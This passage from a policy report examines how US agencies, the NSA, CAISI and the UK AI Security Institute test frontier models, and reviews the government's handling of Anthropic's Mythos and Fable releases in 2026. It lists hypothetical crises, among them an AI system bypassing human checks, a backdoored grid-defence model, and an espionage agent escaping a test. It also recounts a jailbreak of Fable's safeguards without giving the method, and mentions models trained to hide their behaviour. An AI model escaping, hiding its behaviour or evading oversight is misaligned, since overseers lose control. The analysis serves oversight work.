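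Most of the arguments are compatible with dividing the testing between the NSA and CAISI. The NSA could test for abilities that can be assessed only with secret knowledge, such as whether a model can defeat the defenses of a military network, while CAISI handled general tests, relations with developers, and publication. Some overlap would be useful, since a second team sometimes finds what the first one missed. But a developer may give the government no more than 30 days for testing, so the teams would have to work in parallel, and the developer would have to help both.

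If the NSA led testing, most agencies would still depend on another organization's testers. The CIA would be reading outside reports, though from an agency that shares more of its secrets than a civilian institute does. Only the NSA, and to some extent the Pentagon, which it belongs to, would have the work done in-house.

### How Britain joins the two

The British government has kept its main testing team civilian and connected it to the intelligence services through people and partnerships. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it promised a "deepening partnership with the national security community", as quoted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps protect British networks.

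In fall 2025 Adam Beaumont, former AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director of the AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its advisory board includes national security figures. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute promises applicants "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Employers flatter themselves in advertisements, but Leung's role as the prime minister's adviser makes this claim easy to believe.

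A former GCHQ official at the institute knows what the service needs to learn about a new model and whom to tell. The National Cyber Security Centre knows which attackers are active and which British networks are weak, so it can help the institute choose realistic attacks to test. Developers still deal with a civilian body. These ties partly make up for the institute's limited knowledge of secret threats. They help less with its limited knowledge of agency missions, because GCHQ would still have to try a model on its own intercepts.

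Outsiders can't easily tell how much secret material passes between the institute and GCHQ. These links could also lead foreign developers to see the institute as an arm of GCHQ, which would weaken its separation from intelligence operations. Influence in London gives the institute no power over companies in San Francisco.

The United States could copy parts of the British model without a new law. The NSA could post a few testers to CAISI, and CAISI could send some of its staff to the NSA. Moving three senior officials to the White House does not achieve the same thing. It may give them influence with the president's advisers, as Leung has with the prime minister, but it takes experienced people away from a very small center and brings the remaining staff no closer to classified work. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Transformer that it would be good for the United States "to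 be able to do stuff that UK AISI does". Transformer doubts that copying the British model outright would work, partly because the two governments operate so differently.

### Bills to fund CAISI or make testing compulsory

Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, so an administration can shrink or abolish the center fairly easily. Several bills from 2026 would put those duties into law or change who tests models.

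| Bill | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put CAISI into law; authorize $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032; study moving it out of NIST | House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25 |
| Great American AI Act | Authorize $100 million for CAISI; move it out of NIST; have it license outside auditors of AI models | Discussion draft, which its sponsors tried to pass in parts |
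| FRONTIER Act | Require audits, risk assessments and incident reports from frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| Secure AI Development Act | Require developers to give the NSA each frontier model, weights included, before release | Introduced in the Senate |

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the first of these bills, called its $20 million "insufficient". Bullock expects that $20 million would let CAISI do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Obernolte proposed $100 million in committee and then withdrew the amendment. Transformer explains that a House rule limits how much new money such a bill can authorize. Congress would still have to pass a separate spending law to provide the money. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could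 hire, saying that nobody yet knew the right number.

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War or State Department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome bad news about an important industry. The Energy Department already has supercomputers and nuclear weapons scientists. Moving CAISI to the War Department would give the Pentagon something close to in-house expertise, but CAISI would lose much of the distance from military work that may make companies willing to cooperate.

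*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a part of the Great American AI Act that its sponsors turned into a separate bill. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the act places its heaviest demands on the largest developers. The act's independent audits could give agencies another source of evidence, though an auditor checking for catastrophic risk would not test how well a model does an agency's work.

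The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would settle much of the dispute in the NSA's favor. A developer would have to give the agency's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, along with the weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA's testers could then fine-tune the model, which the June executive order does not guarantee. The bill's definition of a frontier model makes no exception for open weights. A developer that broke the rule would get a week's notice to withdraw the model and hand it over. If it failed to do so, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

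Warner's bill would give civilian bodies a smaller role. NIST would keep a register of frontier models and house a new risk board, with members from government, industry and independent research. The board would develop a way to decide which abilities are dangerous. The Commerce Department would sponsor its members for Top Secret clearances, and the intelligence director would have to give them relevant threat information. This access would fix one of the main weaknesses of civilian testing, at least for the board. Other federal agencies could use the NSA's test range if they paid its costs, but they would benefit more if they had testers to send. The NSA's security advice to developers would remain voluntary, so even this bill would not let the agency stop a model's release.

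None of these bills had become law by early December. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to start again.

The November election improved the prospects of a stronger law. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will pass a bill in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He concedes that President Trump would still have to sign it. Compulsory testing would add work for whichever body Congress chose. If that were CAISI, it would need far more people than $10 million a year can pay for. Obernolte's bill would raise its funding starting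 in fiscal 2027, which began in October.

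## Relying on cleared outside experts

Congress may strengthen CAISI in 2027, but an agency that needs a model tested this month has to rely on experts who are available now. Some of them work in national laboratories, research centers, think tanks and universities. Those who are US citizens can get security clearances, and most don't sell the models they would be judging. Before using them, an agency needs to know what they can do, how soon they can start, who will pay them and what it may show them.

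### What an agency would need them for

LawAI wrote its study of emergency hiring with the think tank IAPS, and they published it in November 2025. The two groups interviewed current and former officials and outside experts. They also asked practitioners to suggest AI crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years, and settled on seven:

- A public model pieces together unclassified facts and reveals gaps in the coverage of US spy satellites.
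- A classified warning system issues false alerts and bypasses its human checks.
- A hostile state triggers a backdoor hidden in a model that defends the power grid.
- An American espionage agent escapes from a test and spreads across the internet.
- Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model with strong biological design skills.
- An attacker gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create a new pathogen.
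- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to persuade people online to put it in a reservoir.

LawAI and IAPS listed only crises in which outside experts could add a good deal to what the government can already do, so the list doesn't show how often a crisis would require outsiders.

The work by LawAI and IAPS is more useful as a guide to skills. It sorts AI security experts into eight categories and lists which ones would be needed in each of seven crises. Evaluation and red-teaming appear in all seven, and research into how to understand and control models appears in six. An agency that will need testers in any crisis has a good reason to employ some permanently. It may still need outsiders in an emergency, when an agency that keeps three testers busy in a normal month might need thirty.

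Finding thirty cleared experts would be difficult. The interviews suggested that the government has no comprehensive list of cleared AI security experts, and that agencies often can't see what skills other agencies have. CAISI had just over 20 staff when the study was published. People with deep knowledge of both AI and a second field, such as biology or hacking, were very rare. Specialists from different fields can work together instead, but a crisis would usually end before they learned each other's terminology.

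### National laboratories and research centers

The national laboratories, with their weapons scientists and supercomputers, are probably the best outside source for judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. One person LawAI interviewed said the laboratories have more AI expertise than people generally realize, although they too have trouble recruiting.

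Other FFRDCs do more of the general work. MITRE tests and attacks AI systems, RAND studies how to protect model weights, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory builds AI tools for the Pentagon. LawAI considers these centers the government's most accessible near-term source of experts, because many of their staff already hold clearances and know how agencies work. But it warns that they have too few people to meet the need alone.

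How soon cleared outside experts can start depends mostly on paperwork. Many contracts, especially with intelligence agencies, let the agency redirect the work if its mission demands it. An agency that already has an open-ended contract can usually place a new order within weeks, or two months at most. One that starts from nothing may take up to two years to choose a supplier under the ordinary rules, although it can skip some steps in an emergency. In every case the agency pays, including for the clearances, and a first Top Secret clearance costs more than $5,000.

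Federal procurement rules let a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) see sensitive government and company data that a contractor normally wouldn't get. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private companies. This makes it a better choice than a consulting firm for examining a developer's secrets. An FFRDC has little reason to flatter an AI company, but it depends on the agency that sponsors it and may hesitate to say that one of the agency's favorite projects isn't working.

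A proposed FFRDC for AI at the Commerce Department would give CAISI similar help. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs. The new center's staff would work for its operator, so the government could pay for more testers without making them federal employees. CAISI would still need its own staff to set the center's tasks and check the results. A defense agency would gain less unless the center's staff had clearances and some knowledge of military systems.

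### Think tanks and independent evaluators

Researchers at think tanks and independent evaluators can start work the day a company releases a model, because they don't need a clearance or a government contract. Donors pay for much of their work, so an agency may get it for free. But these researchers see only what is public and what a developer chooses to show them.

The Mythos model illustrates how much outside experts can learn from public evidence. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed that evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear.

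Outsiders can judge how well a model exploits known flaws more easily than they can judge the practical value of its finding new ones, because an attack either works or fails and testers can try several models on the same flaws. To judge the value of finding flaws, a researcher needs to know how many are new, how many are serious and what it would have cost to find them another way. Companies and software maintainers often keep that information private until they have fixed the flaws. Outsiders also can't find out which flaws the NSA already knew about.

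An agency could have learned from Epoch AI's review that it should take Mythos seriously. It could not have learned whether Mythos would break into the agency's classified network, because nobody outside government knows how that network is built. An agency can get around this by clearing a few outside researchers, but they would then have to keep some findings secret. Other researchers could not check those findings, and such checking is one of the main reasons to trust independent research.

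Outside auditors may soon see more than think tanks do. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by December 31. The deadline is part of the White House's effort to carry out its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before knowing which standards the auditors will apply.

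An auditor with access to training records could look for signs that a company had rewarded a model for hiding its behavior, which METR considers hard to detect from the model's answers alone. An agency would benefit only if it could read the findings and had someone able to question them. The company would also be the auditor's client, so an auditor who wanted to keep its business would have a reason to be lenient.

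### Short-term fellows and appointees

An agency can also bring outsiders onto its staff for a limited time. LawAI considers three routes the most promising:

| Route | Who can use it | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, FFRDCs and nonprofits | The agency, the lender or both | Two years, with one extension of up to two more |
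| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Anyone, including company staff | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | No work that regular employees do |
| Schedule A appointment for a critical need | Anyone, including company staff | The agency | 30 days, with one extension to 60 |

Schedule A is a set of exceptions to the government's competitive hiring rules. A critical-need appointment might take days or a couple of weeks to arrange, but the others commonly take three to six months. Borrowing an expert can cost the agency nothing if a university or foundation keeps paying the salary. But the lender can end the loan at any time, and an AI laboratory may want its best people back during the crisis the agency borrowed them for.

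Consultants are barred from doing regular employees' work. Oddly, this means an agency with no testers can appoint a consultant to test a model, but one with a small, overworked team cannot use a consultant just to cover the shortage. LawAI warns that internal reviewers could narrow such a job or refuse to approve it.

Once appointed, outside experts can see whatever their clearance and duties allow. Some agencies grant interim clearances, which can save several months, but others restrict people with interim clearances so much that they can do little useful work. Moving a cleared person from one agency to another can also take weeks or months, because agencies apply different standards, for example on past drug use.

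Two-year appointments give people more time to learn an agency's systems. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that the government's Tech Force had placed about 500 engineers in agencies by November. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes War Force, a Pentagon program that offers two-year jobs to young technical recruits. Such recruits could help an office use AI, but few are likely to have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and those who learn to do so may leave just as they become useful.

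### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

A reserve could avoid most of the delay by hiring and clearing its members before a crisis. In NSPM-11, President Trump told the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve by October 3, 2026. Its members would come from outside government and help "as needed" with AI problems that affect national security.

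The White House required OPM only to "initiate efforts" by that date, so OPM could have met the deadline without enrolling anyone. Crowell & Moring noted in a client alert that the memorandum did not explain how the government would create the Reserve. OPM also had to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, which may hurt recruitment. Several researchers at frontier AI companies had told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a program under that department because of its reputation for bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work.

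On December 1, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website, which a spokesperson confirmed was an error. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) recounts a report by The Washington Sun, which had obtained screenshots. Volunteers would advise the Defense Department in emergencies on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances.

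If applicants must already hold a clearance, the Reserve could start quickly, but it would draw heavily on contractors, research centers and former officials whom agencies can often reach already. If the government sponsors new clearances, as LawAI recommends, the Reserve could include more people from the AI companies, but they might wait a year to see the most secret material. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises "top non-governmental experts", yet many of the best researchers in the United States are foreign citizens and could not join under either rule.

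#### Conflicts of interest

According to the draft site, members would probably become special government employees, a legal status for people an agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year. Unlike ordinary officials, they may keep collecting a salary from an outside employer for the days they serve. Elon Musk's government cost-cutting project, DOGE, also used the status and drew heavy criticism over ethics.

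People with this status are still subject to the most important restriction, a federal criminal law that bars all government employees from taking a substantial part in a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their outside employer's. Company shares can create a conflict as soon as an employee receives them, even if they can't be sold yet. Ethics officials can sometimes grant waivers, but they normally decide case by case, which takes time in an emergency.

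Officials told The Washington Sun that volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. That rule would keep an OpenAI engineer from working on an incident involving an OpenAI model, even though the engineer might know more about the model than anyone else in the Reserve. The engineer could still apply general skills to Anthropic's models, but finding one of them dangerous might help OpenAI win business. Anthropic might also refuse to share its secrets with a competitor's employee.

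OPM was still working on the conflict rules with federal ethics officials when the site appeared. Wolfram quotes a lawyer in the Sun's report, Dan Meyer, who said of such arrangements, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." A strict rule would leave the Reserve relying mainly on academics, nonprofit researchers and people who have left the companies and sold their shares. They could do much of the testing, but fewer of them would know how the newest models work.

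#### Earlier reserves and the Army's executives

The idea of a technical reserve predates NSPM-11. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, proposed in its *Final Report* (2021) a civilian reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year. Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly introduced bills for a similar corps in 2021 and 2023, but Congress did not pass them.

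The new Reserve avoids that obstacle because OPM can create a hiring route for it without a new law. But only Congress can provide dedicated money or allow higher pay than existing rules permit. If members serve unpaid, as the word "volunteers" suggests, their employers may in effect pay for the government's advice. A large AI company could afford this more easily than a small nonprofit, which could give the companies a bigger share of the places.

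In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve and called them senior advisors. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. A commission gives them a rank and a place in the chain of command, which civilian volunteers lack.

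Executives can tell a general which technologies are coming and why a project is moving slowly, but they are less suited to spending three days reading a model's transcripts. Four people also can't cover many emergencies. Sankar, Bosworth and Weil came from companies with an interest in what the Pentagon buys. Agencies would get more help with their hardest judgements if the new Reserve recruited working testers instead of well-known executives.

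### Whether advisers can manage without an insider

Many people who favor permanent staff argue that outside advice is of little use unless someone inside the agency can ask the right question and act on the answer. In the Sun's report, which Wolfram quotes, Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called temporary outside advisers a "band aid" and said the government needs more.

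LawAI cites guidance from the White House budget office that already requires an agency to have enough skilled employees to evaluate a contractor's work and develop alternatives to its advice. Contractors may not direct federal employees, and experts and consultants may lead a project but can't make final policy decisions. These rules address the danger Bell and his colleagues described in 1962, that officials who cannot judge advice will simply approve it.

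The false-alert crisis shows how much outside experts depend on work the agency does beforehand. In the detailed version of the scenario, the system had been learning from live data for months, and its weights gradually shifted until it treated minor military exercises as preparations for an attack. Outside experts worked this out by examining the system, but in a real case they would also want earlier copies of the weights, to see when the behavior began, and records of the data it had learned from. If nobody at the agency had thought to keep these, even the best reservist could not recover them.

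Outside experts would also need an insider to help them get started. Government offices normally take a few weeks to give a new arrival a badge, a computer and access to the right files. An insider can arrange these in advance and explain on the first day how an alert is supposed to reach a commander. Without that help, experts who could travel within hours might spend much of the crisis waiting.

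Outside experts may have left by the time someone has to decide what to do with the results of their investigation. Suppose they think the system has probably drifted but cannot rule out enemy tampering. Before switching the system back on, a commander needs to know whether the repair covers both explanations.

An agency without technical staff can partly protect itself by asking two outside teams the same question. If they disagree, the agency at least learns that the answer is uncertain and can ask each team what evidence would change its mind. This works best for a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a copy of a particular network. It works less well when nobody has noticed the problem, or when both teams rely on the same company's account of its model.

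One or two capable insiders could meet most of this objection for an office that runs a single system. They could keep the records, write the questions and judge the answers, as long as someone could cover for them. LawAI and IAPS, which argue for borrowing experts, also want every agency to start by finding out what AI security skills its own staff have.

The outside experts and the agency's staff would also need to practice together. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge, because their members come from many organizations and have seldom worked together. LawAI suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and agencies work through a simulated crisis. An agency could use the first exercise to check whether its logs are complete and whether a reservist can open them.

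## How each arrangement performed when Claude Mythos appeared

Between April and August 2026, the US government had to find out what Anthropic's Mythos models could do, get them to the agencies that needed them, and decide who else should have them. It drew on the NSA's own staff, Anthropic's engineers and CAISI's testers, so the episode is a reasonable test of how quickly each could help. Some steps took hours and others took months, though in most of the slow ones somebody in government already had the necessary skill.

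The table counts days from April 7, when Anthropic (2026) announced the first version, Mythos Preview, and its early-access program, Project Glasswing.

| Date | Day | What happened | Who in government knew, had access or tested | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 to 29 | −12 to −9 | A leak reveals the model, and Anthropic's private warnings become public | Top officials know | At least 9 days' notice |
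| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; the Treasury warns large banks | Treasury and Federal Reserve know | Same day |
| April 13 | 6 | First government test results appear, in Britain | UK AISI has access and tests | 6 days |
| April 19 to 21 | 12 to 14 | News reports show uneven access | NSA uses the model, CAISI reportedly tests it, CISA has only a briefing | 12 days at most for the NSA |
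| June 2 | 56 | Trump signs an order allowing up to 30 days of early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA get new tasks | 8 weeks |
| About June 9 | 63 | CISA gets Mythos Preview; Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | CISA has access; CAISI apparently tests the new model | 9 weeks for CISA |
| June 12 | 66 | Commerce Department restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Trump and Lutnick decide | 1 day after a warning from Amazon |
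| June 26 | 80 | Commerce reopens Mythos 5 to trusted partners | CAISI and the NSA judge Anthropic's fixes | 14 days |
| June 30 | 84 | Commerce lifts the remaining restrictions | Agency heads approve | 18 days |
| July 6 | 90 | News emerges that CISA is scanning government code with Mythos | CISA uses the model | About 4 weeks after access |
| August | Over 120 | NSA's deputy director asks for access to all models | NSA uses some versions of Mythos | Unresolved |

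### Warnings and the first week

The government had plenty of general warning. According to IFP, people had been pointing out for more than a year that models were getting close to this level of hacking skill. But the specific warning came late. On March 26, a data leak revealed that the model existed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. According to Horizon, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent questioned technology executives about the security of their models shortly before the announcement.

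On April 7, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest American banks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the meeting was possible on short notice partly because many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. In the following days the White House formed an interagency task force, though officials could have arranged both the meeting and the task force in March.

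IFP argues that preparation was lacking partly because there were too few experts to brief policymakers often or in detail. IFP is arguing for CAISI funding, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the hurried meetings are consistent with it. More experts might have turned the general warnings into a plan, though Bessent and Powell didn't need them to tell banks that a danger existed.

The banks' next problem was getting access to the model. Bloomberg Government names five chief executives who attended, and none of their banks was among the launch partners Anthropic listed. JPMorgan Chase was on the list, but its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend. Some of the other banks may have been among the partners Anthropic did not name. Banks without access could hear about the model but not use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

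### Twelve days for the NSA, nine weeks for CISA

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 19, Mitchell reported, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The agency had its own hackers to use the model, but Anthropic's engineers reportedly helped too, so its speed can't be confidently credited to in-house staff alone. Its clear advantage over outsiders was access to classified systems. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays a report that Mythos proved able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours, which nobody without access to them could have found out.

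CISA, which defends civilian networks, waited much longer. Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's abilities, but Mitchell reported on April 21 that CISA still could not use it. A week later, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the NSA and CAISI had access but CISA did not. National Cyber Director Cairncross was among the officials negotiating with Anthropic for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was negotiating too.

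Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA finally got full access in about the second week of June. Even then, Cairncross's office had not given the agency clear rules for using the model. By July 6, a CISA team that runs hacking exercises across government was scanning government software with Mythos. Two people familiar with the work told Reuters that the team had already found many flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

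CISA therefore had people who could use the model, and they got results within about a month of receiving it. Their main obstacle in the first nine weeks was lack of access. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce and may have pushed less hard for access as a result, but Mitchell could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA had slowed it down.

CISA waited nine weeks for Mythos Preview, which is a long time at the current pace of releases. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier models at 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. CISA received Mythos Preview at about the time Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. CISA helps companies decide which flaws to fix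 first, and for two months it had to do this without having used the tool that was finding them.

US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, was building systems that let its staff swap one AI model for another, whoever made it. Such systems shorten the time between receiving a model and using it, but a company must still agree to supply the model.

### From 90 days to 30

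The White House wanted to see the next such model before its release but had little legal basis for requiring this. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examined three laws that a president might use to make developers hand over models for testing. The most likely was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritize its own orders and gather information about industry. Ball and Frazier concluded that it was a poor fit for compelled testing and that the other two were worse. They proposed a voluntary trial of two or three weeks at CAISI. If the results were alarming, CISA could draw on an emergency fund to help exposed organizations protect themselves.

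A voluntary system depends on developers' consent, so its length was open to bargaining. President Trump delayed signing the 90-day draft because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Horizon cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, stepped in to delay it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that lobbying led to the cut to 30 days. Both the delay and the shorter period came from missing authority and political disagreement, which a better testing team could not have removed.

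Testers could have advised on how much time they needed. UK AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, and it later took about a week to assess Kimi K3 with CAISI. A first test of hacking ability therefore fits easily into 30 days, though fine-tuning a model to rule out a hidden ability may not. With a 90-day review, a developer that releases a model every 49 days would have an average of nearly two under review at any time, and its testers and the government's would have to support both reviews. CSIS backs the 30-day review. Thirty days was probably a reasonable choice, even if officials made it for political reasons.

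The order has not guaranteed access. In August, more than 17 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, was still asking for access to all models. DiMolfetta points out that Kosiba did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased one. The NSA had the skill and the formal role of deciding which models count as dangerous, but it could not make a developer cooperate.

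### The June export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic maintains that the government explicitly approved the release. But in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official claimed that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

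On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. By Anthropic's account, officials called the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter barring foreign users arrived in the early evening, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost Fable by about 10 that night.

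The government found a power to stop developers from supplying models, though it had found no clear power to make them submit models for testing. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license. He cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies important to national security, and a rule against exports that could end up with foreign military intelligence.

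For the first time, the Commerce Department treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. It also newly treated using the model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its powers.

Such letters are also quick to issue because few people have to approve them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government had not put this one through interagency review and was not required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. An ordinary license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. This letter needed no approval outside Commerce, so Commerce did not have to hear from other departments' experts.

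#### How a tester would judge the jailbreak

A tester would first reproduce Amazon's method and then give the same task to weaker models that anyone can use. If those models also succeed, the jailbreak adds little to the danger. The tester would also try the method on other kinds of attack, since a jailbreak that works for only one kind is much less useful to a hacker than one that works for many.

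According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's method had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. For comparison, Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including some of its older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. The company had an interest in this result, but independent cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter. A team with access to the models could have checked Anthropic's result in a day or so.

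It isn't clear whether anyone in government made that comparison before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler testified that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. But CAISI's tests a few days earlier seem to have had little influence. Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials in the early discussions, none of them from CAISI or the NSA.

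Both accounts could be true. CAISI's tests may have persuaded officials that the underlying model had very dangerous hacking abilities, without showing whether Amazon's method gave users those abilities. CAISI has not published the results, so outsiders can't check.

The administration may also have had a reason for the June restrictions that no test could address. It had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the restrictions to that worry. Intelligence officers are better placed than model testers to judge whether a customer is passing a model to Beijing.

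#### Eighteen days to undo it

CAISI and the NSA had much more influence over the models' return. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that they had fixed the problem. An unnamed US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate and that Anthropic then made more (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Agency heads gradually approved the result. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often.

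Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That fits the official's account if CAISI thought the safeguards were good overall but still wanted this gap closed. Either way, officials were now waiting for the testers' answer before lifting the controls, whereas they had not needed one on June 12.

Politics probably accounts for some of the 18 days. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross and Bessent clashed over how far the Treasury should be involved. One person told Axios that the dispute drew in far more agencies than a single technical problem should. The White House was also losing staff who understood the technology, including a senior adviser to Cairncross. Published accounts don't show how much of the time was spent on testing and how much on argument.

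Axios's list of participants in the technical talks includes no national laboratory or research center. The outside experts who most affected events were researchers at Amazon, which is a partner of and investor in Anthropic. If an agency had had its own testers, or CAISI's, working on Fable in the days after its release, it might have heard about the jailbreak from them first, along with an assessment of how serious it was.

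### The British response

In April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star. It published its results six days after the announcement, though it may have had the model earlier, so the tests could have taken longer than six days. The report gave banks and ministries a public measurement of what the model could do and a list of what the test had left out. American officials did not give theirs this information. Ball and Frazier, writing about American law for American readers, used the British result to show how dangerous the model was.

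The institute also had to update its findings quickly, and an agency that relied only on the April report would have been out of date within a month. On May 13, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over the simulated industrial plant, where the first version got stuck, in 3 of 10 attempts. It also took over the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, notes that this was the first time any model had completed both.

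British regulators moved about as fast as American ones. By April 10 the Bank of England was planning to meet the heads of banks and insurers about Mythos. The two countries differed more in June, when the Commerce Department's restrictions applied to British users and Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government asked the White House for an exemption. According to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, it was told there was "zero chance". Britain had testers who could judge whether the jailbreak was serious, but it had no say in the decision to restrict access.

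Skill seems to have helped Britain get access. Chatham House reports that the European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, then lost the offer within days. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that UK AISI could test Mythos 5 even though access was otherwise limited to selected American organizations. Britain's close relations with the United States may have mattered as much as the institute's reputation. Neither secured early access in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, though comparable American bodies got it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so the exclusion may have been Anthropic's decision about a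 single model.

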